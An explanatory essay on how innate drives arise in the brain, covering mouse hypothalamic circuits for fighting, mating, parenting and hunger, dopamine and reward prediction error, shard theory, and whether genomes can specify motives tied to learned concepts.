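Mating and fighting compete. In male mice, Lin and colleagues found that most of the cells in the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus (VMHvl) that responded only to males fell below their resting activity when a female was present. Before mounting, stimulating the VMHvl with light made males attack a female in more than 80% of trials. During copulation, the same light often had no effect. Light four times as strong made five of seven males attack even then, though more slowly. After ejaculation, the original light was as effective as it had been before mounting.

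Many VMHvl neurons have an oestrogen receptor, and these neurons affect both mating and fighting. Stimulating them weakly with light made males sniff and mount mice of either sex, while stronger stimulation made them attack, according to *Scalable control of mounting and attack by Esr1+ neurons*. Researchers could switch a male from mounting to attack within one encounter by turning up the light. When Caltech announced the work in 2014, it suggested that the amount of activity in these cells may determine whether a male mates or fights. This is plausible but not certain, because stronger light activates more cells as well as driving each cell harder. Lin and colleagues had found that mating and fighting involve largely different cells within the VMHvl, so the stronger light may have activated a separate group.

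Aggression also lasts longer than the smell or movement that provokes it. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, found a pattern of activity across VMHvl cells that takes most of a minute or longer to fade. It builds as an encounter becomes more violent, and it fades more slowly in more aggressive males. Such a slow signal could keep a mouse ready to fight while its opponent is briefly out of reach.

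In females, mating and aggression depend more clearly on separate cells. A female's response to a male changes with her reproductive state. A virgin may accept him as a mate, while a mother nursing pups attacks him. *Make war not love* (2022) identifies two subtypes of VMHvl neuron, one that controls sexual receptivity in virgins and another that controls aggression in mothers.

### Parenting

Virgin female laboratory mice generally look after pups they have never met, while virgin males usually attack them. To find out whether the males have the circuitry for care, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014), in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, tested virgin males with a mutation that disables the vomeronasal organ, a structure in the nose that detects chemical signals from other animals. Most of these males did not attack pups, and many gathered them into the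 nest and groomed them. They had never been fathers, so the circuitry for parenting must have been there already, suppressed by the smell of the pups.

The change also happens naturally. Males still attacked pups 10 to 12 days after mating. By 17 to 20 days, just before their own litters were born, none attacked and half behaved like fathers. By 25 to 27 days, all of them behaved like fathers. Given this timing, practice with their own pups is unlikely to have started the change, though the males had been living with a pregnant female.

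Wu and colleagues found that parenting activates cells in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, many of which produce a small protein called galanin. When the researchers destroyed more than half of the galanin cells, only 14% of mated males cared for pups, compared with 75% of males in a control group. After similar damage, most mothers failed to carry their pups back to the nest. Many virgin females with this damage attacked pups, but mothers did not, so mating seems to suppress attacks by some other route as well. Destroying a different type of cell in the same area had no effect on parenting.

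Switching the galanin cells on with light had the opposite effect. Virgin males attacked pups in 18 of 19 trials without the light, but in only two of 18 with it. When the light was on, they often groomed the pups at length rather than simply avoiding them.

Different galanin cells control different parts of parenting. Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018) found in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour* that the cells receive input from more than 20 brain areas and form largely separate groups that send signals to different places. Stimulating the group that connects to the periaqueductal grey, a part of the brainstem that organises many innate actions, made mice groom pups more but did not make them work harder to reach pups on the other side of a barrier.

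Stimulating the galanin cells' connection to the ventral tegmental area, a source of dopamine, made mice climb the barrier more often but did not change how they treated the pups. Some virgin males climbed over and then attacked them. The galanin cells are normally active only when a mouse is being parental, so effort and care occur together. The experiment separated them, which suggests that genes can build one pathway that makes pups worth reaching and another that promotes gentle treatment, rather than a single circuit for wanting to look after pups.

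Stimulating a third pathway, to the medial amygdala, reduced fighting between adult males, so parenting circuits affect other behavior too. Galanin cells in mothers also became less active when the mothers ate, perhaps because feeding circuits inhibit these cells. A mother cannot groom a pup and eat at the same time, and such inhibition may help determine which she does.

### Company

Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which did both of these parenting studies, has since found a similar arrangement for social contact. Liu, Rahman and colleagues reported in 2025 that mice kept alone seek out other mice more eagerly when they get the chance, much as hungry mice eat more. One group of neurons in the preoptic area is active during isolation, and another during reunion. Activity in the isolation neurons is unpleasant and makes mice look for company, while the reunion neurons help end the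 search.

The circuit behind a mouse's need for company relies heavily on touch. Isolated mice still needed company when they could see, hear and smell other mice through a divider. Touch is therefore a proxy cue, a simple sensation that usually accompanies the presence of other mice. The drive also varies in strength, since one laboratory strain reacted much more strongly to isolation than another.

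### What experience and hormones change

These circuits can change a great deal, even though they don't learn in the way the cortex does. Male mice that repeatedly win fights become more aggressive. In *Experience-dependent plasticity in an innate social behavior is mediated by hypothalamic LTP* (2020), Stagkourakis, Spigolon and colleagues traced part of this effect to connections from a region beside the amygdala to the oestrogen-sensitive cells of the VMHvl, which became stronger after several days of victories. Strengthening these connections with light increased the effect of winning, and weakening them with light reduced it.

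About a quarter of the males did not become more aggressive after the same training, even though all the males were inbred and nearly identical genetically. The males that did not change had less testosterone, and their connections had not strengthened. Giving them testosterone strengthened the connections and made them more aggressive.

Byrnes compares this case to a counter in a computer program, though the comparison probably simplifies what fighting does to the brain as a whole. Caltech researchers expect the training to change several sites, and *Potentiation of divergent medial amygdala pathways* (2020) found two. Attacking strengthens one pathway from the amygdala that affects how long attacks last and another that affects how often they happen. Traumatic stress also increases aggression partly through these pathways.

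The way the VMHvl distinguishes males from females is a harder case for Byrnes. In sexually experienced males, the two sexes activate clearly different sets of cells. *Social behaviour shapes hypothalamic neural ensemble representations of conspecific sex* reports that in inexperienced males the sets overlap. They separate as a male gains experience, but not if he can only investigate other mice and cannot mount or attack them. Thirty minutes of sexual experience with a female was enough to start the separation, and the male was ready to attack other males the next day.

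Ann Kennedy, one of the study's lead researchers, said in Neuroscience News' *Nature or Nurture?* that people had regarded this region as "more like a plumbing system than a computer". Anderson concluded that even the circuits for supposedly innate behaviours are less hardwired than he and others had thought. The finding goes beyond a counter, because experience changes which cells respond to what. But it doesn't show that the region can learn just anything, because half an hour is very little training and mouse after mouse develops the same useful distinction. Some of the change may also come from areas that send signals to the VMHvl, including parts of the amygdala that Byrnes already counts as learning from scratch.

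Hormones can alter a drive without any relevant experience. At puberty, the testes and ovaries begin to release much more testosterone and oestrogen, which act on receptors in the hypothalamus and change how its cells respond. Sexual interest rises at the same time. Replacing testosterone in men whose bodies make too little usually increases their sexual desire, which is evidence that the link is causal. A motive that first appears at 13 may therefore depend on circuitry that has been present since infancy but becomes active only when hormone levels rise.

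In female mice the changes can follow a cycle of a few days. *Reproductive function and behaviors* describes VMHvl cells that promote sexual receptivity. Their connections to one nearby region are most extensive when the female is fertile, while their connections to two other regions stay constant.

Parenthood brings further hormones, including prolactin, which is best known for its role in making milk and acts directly on the galanin cells involved in parenting. *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation* reports that prolactin excited 11 of 13 such cells in brain tissue from virgin male mice. Experience also alters cells in the same area. *Revisiting medial preoptic area plasticity induced in male mice by sexual experience* (Jean, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) found that a single mating changed these cells' connections and made males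 copulate more efficiently afterward.

### From mice to people

Stimulating a circuit in a mouse proves less about human motives than the dramatic behaviour suggests. Stimulating neurons with light makes many cells fire together in a way that may never happen naturally. *Parenting*, a review of parental circuits, cautions that no single population of neurons is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, since each works within brain-wide circuits. And because the experiments measure actions and mice cannot report feelings, we don't know whether a mouse that attacks a rubber glove feels anything like anger.

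The effect of a cell type also depends on the brain around it. Activating the oestrogen-sensitive VMHvl cells makes females of one mouse strain attack, but makes females of another strain respond with sexual behaviour, according to *Ventromedial Nucleus of the Hypothalamus Neurons Under the Magnifying Glass*. Social circumstances can matter as much as strain. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Social control of hypothalamus-mediated male aggression*, found that stimulating the ventromedial hypothalamus made males that lived alone attack under almost any conditions. It made males that lived in groups attack in another male's territory only if the researchers had disabled their sense for social odours. If living in a group can override the circuit in a mouse, a human's much larger cortex may well do so too, so finding the same cell type in people would not tell us how much it influences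 what they do.

Of these drives, hunger has the best direct evidence from humans. A few children have mutations that prevent them from making the hormone leptin. Their weight is normal at birth, but they are intensely hungry from infancy and gain weight very fast. In 1997, British researchers described two cousins with the condition, one who weighed 86 kilograms at age eight and another who weighed 29 kilograms at age two. When Sadaf Farooqi and colleagues gave an affected nine-year-old girl daily leptin injections, she ate less and lost 16 kilograms in a year. Her family and her culture's attitudes to food stayed the same, so the leptin must have changed how much she wanted to eat.

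Leptin can also make the appeal of food depend on whether the body needs it. Before treatment, two young patients in another of Farooqi's studies liked pictures of food whether or not they had just eaten. After a week of leptin, they liked the pictures less when they had just eaten. Activity in the striatum changed in a similar way.

The melanocortin 4 receptor lies further along the same pathway. Chemicals from POMC neurons activate it and reduce appetite, while the protein that AgRP neurons are named after blocks it. Mutations in the receptor's gene are the most common single-gene cause of severe obesity. In one of the Cambridge group's experiments, people with such mutations chose freely among three versions of chicken korma that looked and tasted alike but differed in fat. They ate almost twice as much of the high-fat version as lean volunteers did. The mutations therefore affect how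 much fat people seek as well as how much they eat, even when they cannot taste the difference and the dish is one they learned to like.

Prader-Willi syndrome shows that such a drive can change with age. It arises when several genes that are normally active on the chromosome 15 inherited from the father are missing or inactive. Affected babies feed so weakly that many need a feeding tube. Later in childhood, many develop a hunger that meals do not satisfy, and their families often have to lock up food. The syndrome tells us less about mechanism than leptin deficiency does, because it involves several genes, low levels of several hormones and often intellectual disability. Researchers have not settled which cells cause the hunger.

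There is much less evidence on human aggression. *The Role of the Lateral Hypothalamus in Violent Intraspecific Aggression* reports that the sites in the hypothalamus that produce attacks on members of the same species lie in corresponding places in every species studied so far, including humans. But the human cases come from a handful of patients who needed brain surgery. In 2002, French doctors described a man with Parkinson's disease who became aggressive when they stimulated the region of his hypothalamus and calmed down when the stimulation stopped. Such isolated reports suggest that the human hypothalamus can provoke aggression, but not that it accounts for much ordinary human violence. For parenting, there is no counterpart to leptin deficiency, meaning a human disorder in which replacing one missing hormone restores a parent's concern for a child.

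Anatomy gives some reason to expect these drives to work similarly in humans and mice. In 2025, Tadross and colleagues published an atlas of the human hypothalamus based on more than 400,000 cells. Most types of neuron had a close match in the mouse. But POMC neurons differed considerably between the species, as did the amounts of several receptors, including some that matter for obesity drugs. These differences were in the appetite system, the drive circuit researchers understand best.

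### Behaviour without a cortex

Some motivated behaviour survives when most of the cortex is missing, whether because of surgery or abnormal development. Cats still show rage after most of the forebrain is removed, as long as the hypothalamus remains intact (Falkner and Lin, 2014, *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression*). Rats whose brainstem is separated from everything above it, including the hypothalamus, still swallow sweet liquids and reject bitter ones placed in their mouths. But they do not look for food and will starve with food beside them. The brainstem is therefore enough for accepting or rejecting food in the mouth, but looking for food depends on higher regions.

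*Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), by the neuroscientist Björn Merker, collects evidence from rats that lost their cortex soon after birth. These rats grow up to eat, play, defend themselves and mate, and females can raise pups to maturity. These behaviours are all flawed, and some components are missing, but a casual visitor to the laboratory might not notice anything wrong.

Merker also spent a week with families of young children who had hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most of the cortex before birth. The children were awake and responsive. They smiled and laughed when pleased, and fussed or arched their backs when displeased. Some preferred particular people, toys or pieces of music. A few acted on their preferences within the limits of severe disability, for instance by kicking to make a hanging toy move.

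The children's laughter and distress fit the view that innate emotional reactions do not need a cortex. Their preferences are harder to interpret. A child can like a familiar tune only because of experience, so these children must have learned it with some part of the brain. Many children with hydranencephaly keep the cerebellum, parts of the striatum and some cortex, and the learning might have happened in any of these. Merker also drew on reports from parents and other carers, who notice reactions that a stranger would miss but may also see a preference in a smile that had some other cause.

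## How does a built-in reward become a learned want?

Most accounts of how people come to want things such as a familiar tune, money or good exam results start from a measure of surprise. Psychologists developed this measure in the 1970s to explain how animals learn from signals, and in the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned it into a general learning method.

### Reward prediction error

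A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In Sutton and Barto's method, temporal-difference learning, the learner keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward will follow each situation. Whenever the situation changes, it calculates the error, δ:

δ = r + γV(new) − V(old)

r is any reward that has just arrived, V(old) is what the learner expected before the change, and V(new) is what it expects now. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learner then adds αδ to V(old), where α is the learning rate.

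Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and food worth 10 units follows a second later. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1. The light is worth nothing to the animal at first. Because the animal can't predict when the light will come on, its expectation just beforehand stays at zero, so the error when the light appears equals the light's current value.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the food is due | Value of the light afterwards |
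|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 10 | about 10 | about 0 | about 10 |
| 11 (no food) | about 10 | about −10 | about 5 |

On the first trial the food is completely unexpected, and the light's value rises by half of the prediction error. On the second, the light already predicts some reward, so the food is only half as surprising. By the tenth, the light produces nearly all the surprise and the food almost none. When the experimenter withholds the food on trial 11, the negative error halves the light's value. Genes need only make food rewarding to a hungry animal and supply the learning rule, without specifying anything about lights.

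### Does dopamine carry this signal?

In the early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys receiving drops of juice. An unexpected drop made the neurons fire in a burst. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal preceded the juice, the burst came at the signal, and the juice had little effect. If the juice failed to arrive, the neurons fired less than usual at the moment it was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in 1997 that temporal-difference learning predicts all three responses.

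Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning or merely accompanies it. Rats that know one signal predicts sugar water normally learn little about a second signal that appears alongside it, because the sugar water no longer surprises them. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons as the sugar water arrived, imitating the burst of dopamine that a surprising reward would cause. The rats then learned about the second signal.

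Berridge and Robinson (1998) had argued in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* that dopamine is responsible for neither the pleasure of a reward nor learning about it. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine still made the facial movements that normally accompany a pleasant taste, and could still learn to dislike a taste. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine gives rewards and their signals "incentive salience", which attracts an animal to them and makes it want them. Steinberg's result makes it hard to rule out any role for dopamine in learning, but dopamine could affect both wanting and learning.

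More recently, researchers have disputed whether dopamine matches the formula exactly. Dopamine in the striatum often climbs steadily as an animal nears a reward, which looks more like a signal of value than of prediction error. Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard tested this in 2020 by suddenly moving mice closer to the reward in a virtual corridor. Dopamine rose sharply and fell again, as a prediction error signal should, whereas a value signal would have stayed at the new level.

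Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed a different account in 2022, in which dopamine helps an animal look back from a reward to work out what caused it. When they gave mice sugar water at random times, the mice's dopamine response grew with experience. The standard model doesn't predict this, because a reward that remains unpredictable should not become more surprising. Uchida's group has since given mice extra water without the usual signal, and found that prediction error explains the recordings better if the model represents the wait between trials realistically. Joshua Dudman's group reported in 2023 that dopamine can set how fast a mouse learns instead of supplying the prediction error.

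Prediction error is still the best simple description of many dopamine recordings, but probably not of every dopamine signal in the brain. In the comments on *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes acknowledges that it is controversial whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all, and thinks much of the disagreement is about how broadly to define the term. None of these groups dispute that food can make an arbitrary signal attractive, and this matters more for the origin of motives than the details of the learning rule do.

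### Money, praise and school grades

Once the light is worth 10 units, its arrival produces a positive error even if no food follows. A tone that regularly comes just before the light can therefore gain value from the light alone. A reward like the light, which gets its value from an earlier association with another reward, is called a second-order reward.

People learn to want money, and chimpanzees can learn to value something like it. In 1936 the psychologist John Wolfe described chimpanzees that worked for poker chips, which they could put into a vending machine to get grapes. They worked almost as hard for the chips as for the grapes, but showed little interest in brass tokens they couldn't exchange for anything.

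*Everything you want is learned and that changes everything* applies the same reasoning to a child whose parents celebrate every A. The child comes to crave the grade itself, and then starts to enjoy whatever produces it, such as careful revision. The essay also argues that even the wish for social acceptance is learned, and is common only because rejection leads to isolation and danger almost everywhere. That claim is much less secure than the one about grades, since mice have circuits in the hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant, and humans may have something similar. Praise could be both a built-in and a learned reward, because a baby might find a warm tone of voice pleasant without learning but would have to learn what "well done" means.

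Adults also have goals that no single association could produce. In *Two subsystems*, another part of his series, Byrnes gives the example of wanting to get out of debt. Innate drives make some consequences of debt unpleasant, but a person has to learn what debt is, what those consequences are and how to avoid them.

In the example, the light lost half its value on trial 11, when the food failed to arrive. Learned wants often fade like this. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes mentions that people with depression may find once-enjoyable activities unpleasant and then lose the desire to do them. But many wants last longer than the formula suggests. Peter Holland and Robert Rescorla showed in 1975 that rats reacted less to a signal for food after the experimenters made the food unappealing, but reacted as strongly as before to a second signal that had only ever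 preceded the first. The second signal seems to have gained its own value, which no longer depended on how appealing the rats found the food.

The psychologist Gordon Allport made a similar claim about people in 1937. A man who went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea after he retires and no longer needs the wages. Allport called this the functional autonomy of motives. The sailor is weaker evidence than the rats, because life at sea may also have given him friends, excitement and pride, any of which could have sustained the want.

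Another possibility is that the brain sometimes stops revising certain wants. Byrnes suggests that people learn compassion from encounters in which innate circuitry detects another person, and that this learning pauses when nobody is there. A person could then go on caring about distant strangers for years without ever meeting them.

### Habits and goals

A rat may press a lever for food because it wants the food, or because pressing has become automatic. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson at Cambridge published a way to tell the difference, called outcome devaluation. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. Then, with no lever present, they made some rats ill after they ate the food they had worked for, and others ill after they ate the free food.

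When the lever returned, it no longer produced any food, so pressing it could not teach the rats anything about the food's new value. Rats that had come to dislike the food they used to work for pressed the lever less than the others. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced this food and that this food was now bad. Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed.

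Adams then found that more training could remove this sensitivity. Rats that had pressed for food 100 times cut back after the food became unpleasant, but rats that had pressed 500 times kept pressing, even though they would not eat the food. Their pressing had begun with an innate reward but had become a habit that no longer depended on wanting the food.

It is less clear how easily human actions turn into habits in this way. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had practised pressing a button for a snack over several days kept pressing after eating their fill of it, while people with less practice slowed down. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits by giving people more practice. People do have habits, but a few days in a laboratory may be too little to create them, or people may revert to thinking about their goals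 when they know someone is testing them.

Even goal-directed animals do not automatically adjust their goals when their bodily needs change. In a study published in 1992, Bernard Balleine trained rats to work for a new food when they were not hungry, and then made them hungry. The hungry rats worked no harder for the food unless they had already eaten it while hungry. Likewise, rats trained while hungry did not slow down when they were full unless they had previously eaten the food while full.

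Hunger makes food more pleasant to eat, but a rat has to eat a particular food while hungry to learn how much it is worth in that state. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. An innate drive like hunger therefore affects how much an animal wants a food partly through what the animal has learned about its own reactions to eating it.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Animals may not need this experience to find a signal attractive. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Mike Robinson and Berridge trained 12 rats with a metal lever that appeared together with a sound. Each time the lever appeared, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rats hated it, and after at least 50 pairings they turned away from the lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever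 was paired with sugar water, which they liked, and a third with nothing.

The researchers then injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together imitate a severe sodium shortage, a condition the animals had never experienced. The next day the salt lever appeared without salt water. The rats approached it on its first appearance, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. They took no extra interest in the lever that predicted nothing, and their interest in the sugar lever did not change.

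The researchers gave the rats the salt water again only afterwards, and this time the rats responded as if it tasted good. Several days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, the rats were much less drawn to the lever, although they had not tasted the strong salt water in the meantime.

Robinson and Berridge describe the change by adding a term to the temporal-difference formula:

V = (r + log κ) + γV(new)

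Here r is the value the animal has already learned, and κ (kappa) represents its current bodily state. When the state is the same as in training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the learned value is unchanged. Suppose r is −1 for the salt lever and the rat expects nothing further. If sodium shortage raises κ to 20, log κ is about 3, and the lever's value rises from −1 to about 2 without any new learning.

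This describes the change but does not fully explain it. The shortage made only the salt lever more attractive, so the rats must have remembered that this lever meant saltiness, not just something nasty. Innate circuitry could then set the value of the expected taste according to the body's current needs. The rats still had to learn which lever went with salt, and nibbling the sugar lever may have taught them to treat a lever as attractive. But they had no opportunity to learn that salt was worth having, so a model that stores a single number for each signal cannot account for the change.

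Recordings from individual cells show the same sudden change. According to *"Wanting" what was never "liked"* (2009), cells in rats' ventral pallidum, a region that receives input from the striatum, normally responded to a signal for sugar but not to one for strong salt. The first time the rats encountered the salt signal when they were short of sodium, the cells responded to it too.

The result seems to conflict with Balleine's finding that rats needed experience before hunger changed how hard they worked. Robinson and Berridge note that rats in some earlier salt experiments likewise failed to work for salt until they had tasted it while deprived. They propose that bodily need directly changes the appeal of a signal that is present, while choosing an action relies more on remembered values. In other experiments, though, deprived rats immediately pressed harder on a lever that had produced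 salt. That lever was both a signal and a means of getting salt, so they could have pressed harder for either reason.

### Birds and other animals that train themselves

Food, salt and juice come from outside the animal, but a young zebra finch learning to sing is rewarded by its own judgement of its performance. It listens to an adult, stores a memory of the song, and practises thousands of times. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that some of the bird's dopamine neurons respond to whether a note comes out closer to or further from the remembered song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these error signals.

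Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues demonstrated the signal in 2016 by playing distorted sound over one syllable of a finch's song, so that the bird seemed to hear itself make a mistake. Activity in dopamine neurons fell after the distorted syllable and rose when the bird heard the same syllable without distortion. The researchers gave the birds no food for singing well. These finches learn their song from an adult and must also learn how to sing it, but they inherit a tendency to find a close match to that song rewarding.

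In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes describes a problem with designing a bird to find good singing rewarding. If practice were only as rewarding as the song was good, a beginner would give up and look for food instead, even though the worst singers need the most practice. Rewarding improvement would not help a bird that improves very slowly. Byrnes's solution is to send different rewards to different parts of the brain. One reward, based on how the song sounds, trains the song circuits, and another makes practising worthwhile. Fruit flies provide some evidence that brains can do this, since they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to separate compartments of the area where flies learn associations.

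*Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain* (Leopold and Averbeck, 2021) extends this idea to young vertebrates in general. It describes the hypothalamus as a tutor and the telencephalon, which includes the cortex and striatum, as its student. Innate drives and biases push a young animal to explore, play, fight and, in primates, look at faces. These activities may help it survive now, and they also give its learning regions the experience they need. When a behaviour satisfies a need, the hypothalamus can signal success through the dopamine system. As the learning regions improve, they take over more of the animal's behaviour and can override the drives that trained them.

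Several large bundles of fibres link the tutor and the student, although in the simplest version of this arrangement they would not need a direct connection, because making the animal explore would be enough to train the student. The proposal brings together a lot of anatomy and fits the behaviour of young animals, but it is an interpretation rather than an experimental result. It depends on many hypothalamic circuits being active early, and Leopold and Averbeck acknowledge that researchers know little about when particular circuits begin to work.

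### From simple rewards to adult values

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 that nearly all human values grow out of such learning. In their shard theory, a value is a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in circumstances where earlier rewards strengthened it. *Shard theory is it true for humans* repeats their example of a baby who enjoys juice. The reward first strengthens grabbing a pouch that is in view. Later it strengthens moving around to look for one, and then thinking about where one might be. The child ends up wanting juice and able to plan how to get it, even though the innate circuitry responded only to something like a sweet taste.

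The same process could produce a value as complex as friendship. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, gives the example of a person who finds it rewarding to see a friend smile. The reward makes the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, more likely in similar situations. After many such occasions, the person values the friendship for itself and not just as a way to get smiles.

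This account fits much of the evidence from animals, including second-order rewards that keep their value and habits that persist after losing their original purpose. The salt experiment is harder to explain. Approaching the salt lever had never brought the rats any reward, so past reward cannot have created their attraction to it. Innate drives evidently do more than train values, because they can also change what an animal wants from one day to the next. Shard theory could allow for this, but its definition of a shard is too vague for anyone to predict which wants a bodily need should alter.

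Beren Millidge, an AI researcher with a background in neuroscience, thinks the innate part matters less. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), he proposes that human values are mainly social and exist as webs of associations between words and concepts in the cortex. He thinks these values are only loosely connected to innate drives and can change and guide behaviour independently of them. This would explain how someone can adopt a principle after reading one book. It conflicts with Byrnes's view that every desire comes ultimately from innate rewards. The two views are hard to test against each other because a person who adopts a principle usually also gains approval, company or pride from it.

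Byrnes guesses, with low confidence, that a reasonably complete description of the human hypothalamus, which contains much of the innate reward circuitry, might take a few thousand lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a computer program), and certainly not millions. Even if the description is that short, the circuitry could have a very large influence on what a person comes to want. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he points out that a program trained to win at the board game Othello would learn to lose just as skilfully if its programmers swapped the reward for winning with the penalty for losing.

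## Can genes specify a motive that refers to a learned concept?

The human genome could easily hold a few thousand lines of pseudocode, but not a list of the brain's connections. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the units in which DNA stores information. Each has four possibilities and so holds 2 bits, which gives a total of about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, because 2³⁶ is roughly that number. Listing the target of every synapse would therefore take about 3.6 million billion bits, or 450 terabytes. That is about 580,000 times what the genome could hold, even if the whole genome described the brain.

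A genome can have enough room to specify the wiring of a much smaller nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and worms of one inbred strain have largely the same wiring. A table of which neurons connect to which needs about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million.

The arithmetic rules out a genome that lists human synapses one by one, but not a genome that builds them by rule. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" wires a grid of any size, just as a short computer program can print a million digits of pi. But a short program cannot print a million digits that follow no pattern. There are at most 2^(6.2 billion) different genomes of human length and vastly more possible wiring diagrams, so most diagrams have no genome that could build them. The few that genes can build may still include very useful ones.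 Genes can also leave out whatever the environment reliably supplies. Cosmides and Tooby pointed out decades ago that genes need not describe how objects fall if every child will see objects falling.

The size of the genome is therefore a good reason to think that experience or chance settles most of the brain's fine detail, but we can infer little from it about motives. If Byrnes's description of the hypothalamus ran to 5,000 lines of 50 characters, it would take up 250 kilobytes, less than a thousandth of the genome's capacity. DNA stores instructions less efficiently than this comparison implies, but the genome has plenty of room to spare.

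### Networks built from a small genome

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, uses the same arithmetic to argue for more innate content. He thinks that most animal behaviour is innate because animals have so little time to learn it. A colt can walk within hours and a spider can hunt from birth. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth and another starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, the first will usually outcompete the second. Since genes cannot list the connections behind these abilities, evolution must have compressed them into wiring rules, a compression Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. Evolution could probably have given humans a larger genome, since the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times as large, but Zador suspects that the bottleneck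 is useful because rules short enough to fit may also be general enough to work in new situations.

Byrnes could accept most of Zador's examples, since a brainstem can make a colt walk. Zador also cites evidence that monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them at first sight, which would be harder for Byrnes to explain if the preference came from the cortex. But the face-deprived monkeys that Arcaro and colleagues later studied looked longer at hands than at faces.

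Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). A large network represented the brain and did a task such as recognising handwritten digits, while a much smaller network represented the genome. Each neuron in the large network had a binary label, a little like the chemical tags on the surface of a cell. The small network took the labels of two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, trained the small one to reproduce its connection strengths, rebuilt the large network from the small one's approximation, and repeated the cycle.

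The large digit network had about 600,000 weights and reached 98% accuracy with ordinary training. A small network with 322 times fewer weights could build a version of it that was 94% accurate before any training. Shuffling that version's weights cut its accuracy to 10%, the level expected from guessing. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy before training, compared with 89% after full training. A network that played the video game BeamRider kept nearly all its skill at about 3,500-fold compression.

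Compression sometimes improved the result. Uncompressed networks often learned to make a simulated cheetah tumble or slide on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. Networks compressed 4.9-fold made it run normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by 50%. Compression did not help in another test, where a network built for digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a random one.

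These experiments show that compact rules can build a network with a specific skill, which refutes the simplest version of the claim that genomes are too small for innate knowledge. They are weaker evidence about how evolution works, because the method copies what a network has learned back into its genome, which Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. The compression is also far short of 580,000-fold, although a larger brain might compress further, since in principle the small network needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), from Zador's laboratory, drops the earlier model's assumption that a genome always builds the same network. A real genome can produce many different wirings.

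Recognising a digit is also easier than fearing death because the researchers had fixed in advance which units would receive the picture and which unit would stand for each digit. Genes that made people fear death would have to connect fear to an idea that forms years after birth, in neurons that differ from person to person.

### Fear and the idea of death

Alex Turner built a general argument on this difficulty in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He begins with an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will probably learn a concept of a tree, but before training nobody knows which parts of the network will represent it. The engineer therefore can't write code in advance that rewards the AI based on that concept.

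Genes face a similar obstacle, Turner argues. A person's idea of death belongs to a learned model of the world, which is probably in the cortex. If the cortex starts with nearly random connections, different neurons will come to represent death in different people. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person. A circuit that produces fear at the thought of death needs a signal from the neurons that represent death, but genes lay down the brain's wiring plan before those neurons come to represent it. Turner concludes that genes cannot specify a circuit that becomes active when, and only when, a person is thinking about death. For the same reason, he thinks they cannot specify circuits that detect thoughts about family, being swindled, gaining power or another person's higher status.

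He makes an exception for signals that come directly from the senses. The cells that carry signals out of the eye are in predictable places, so genes could connect them to a circuit that recognises a cute face and releases a reward. He also accepts that genes affect all of these motives indirectly, since they help to build the whole brain. The argument works even if the cortex doesn't start completely blank, as long as the concept forms later and in an unpredictable place.

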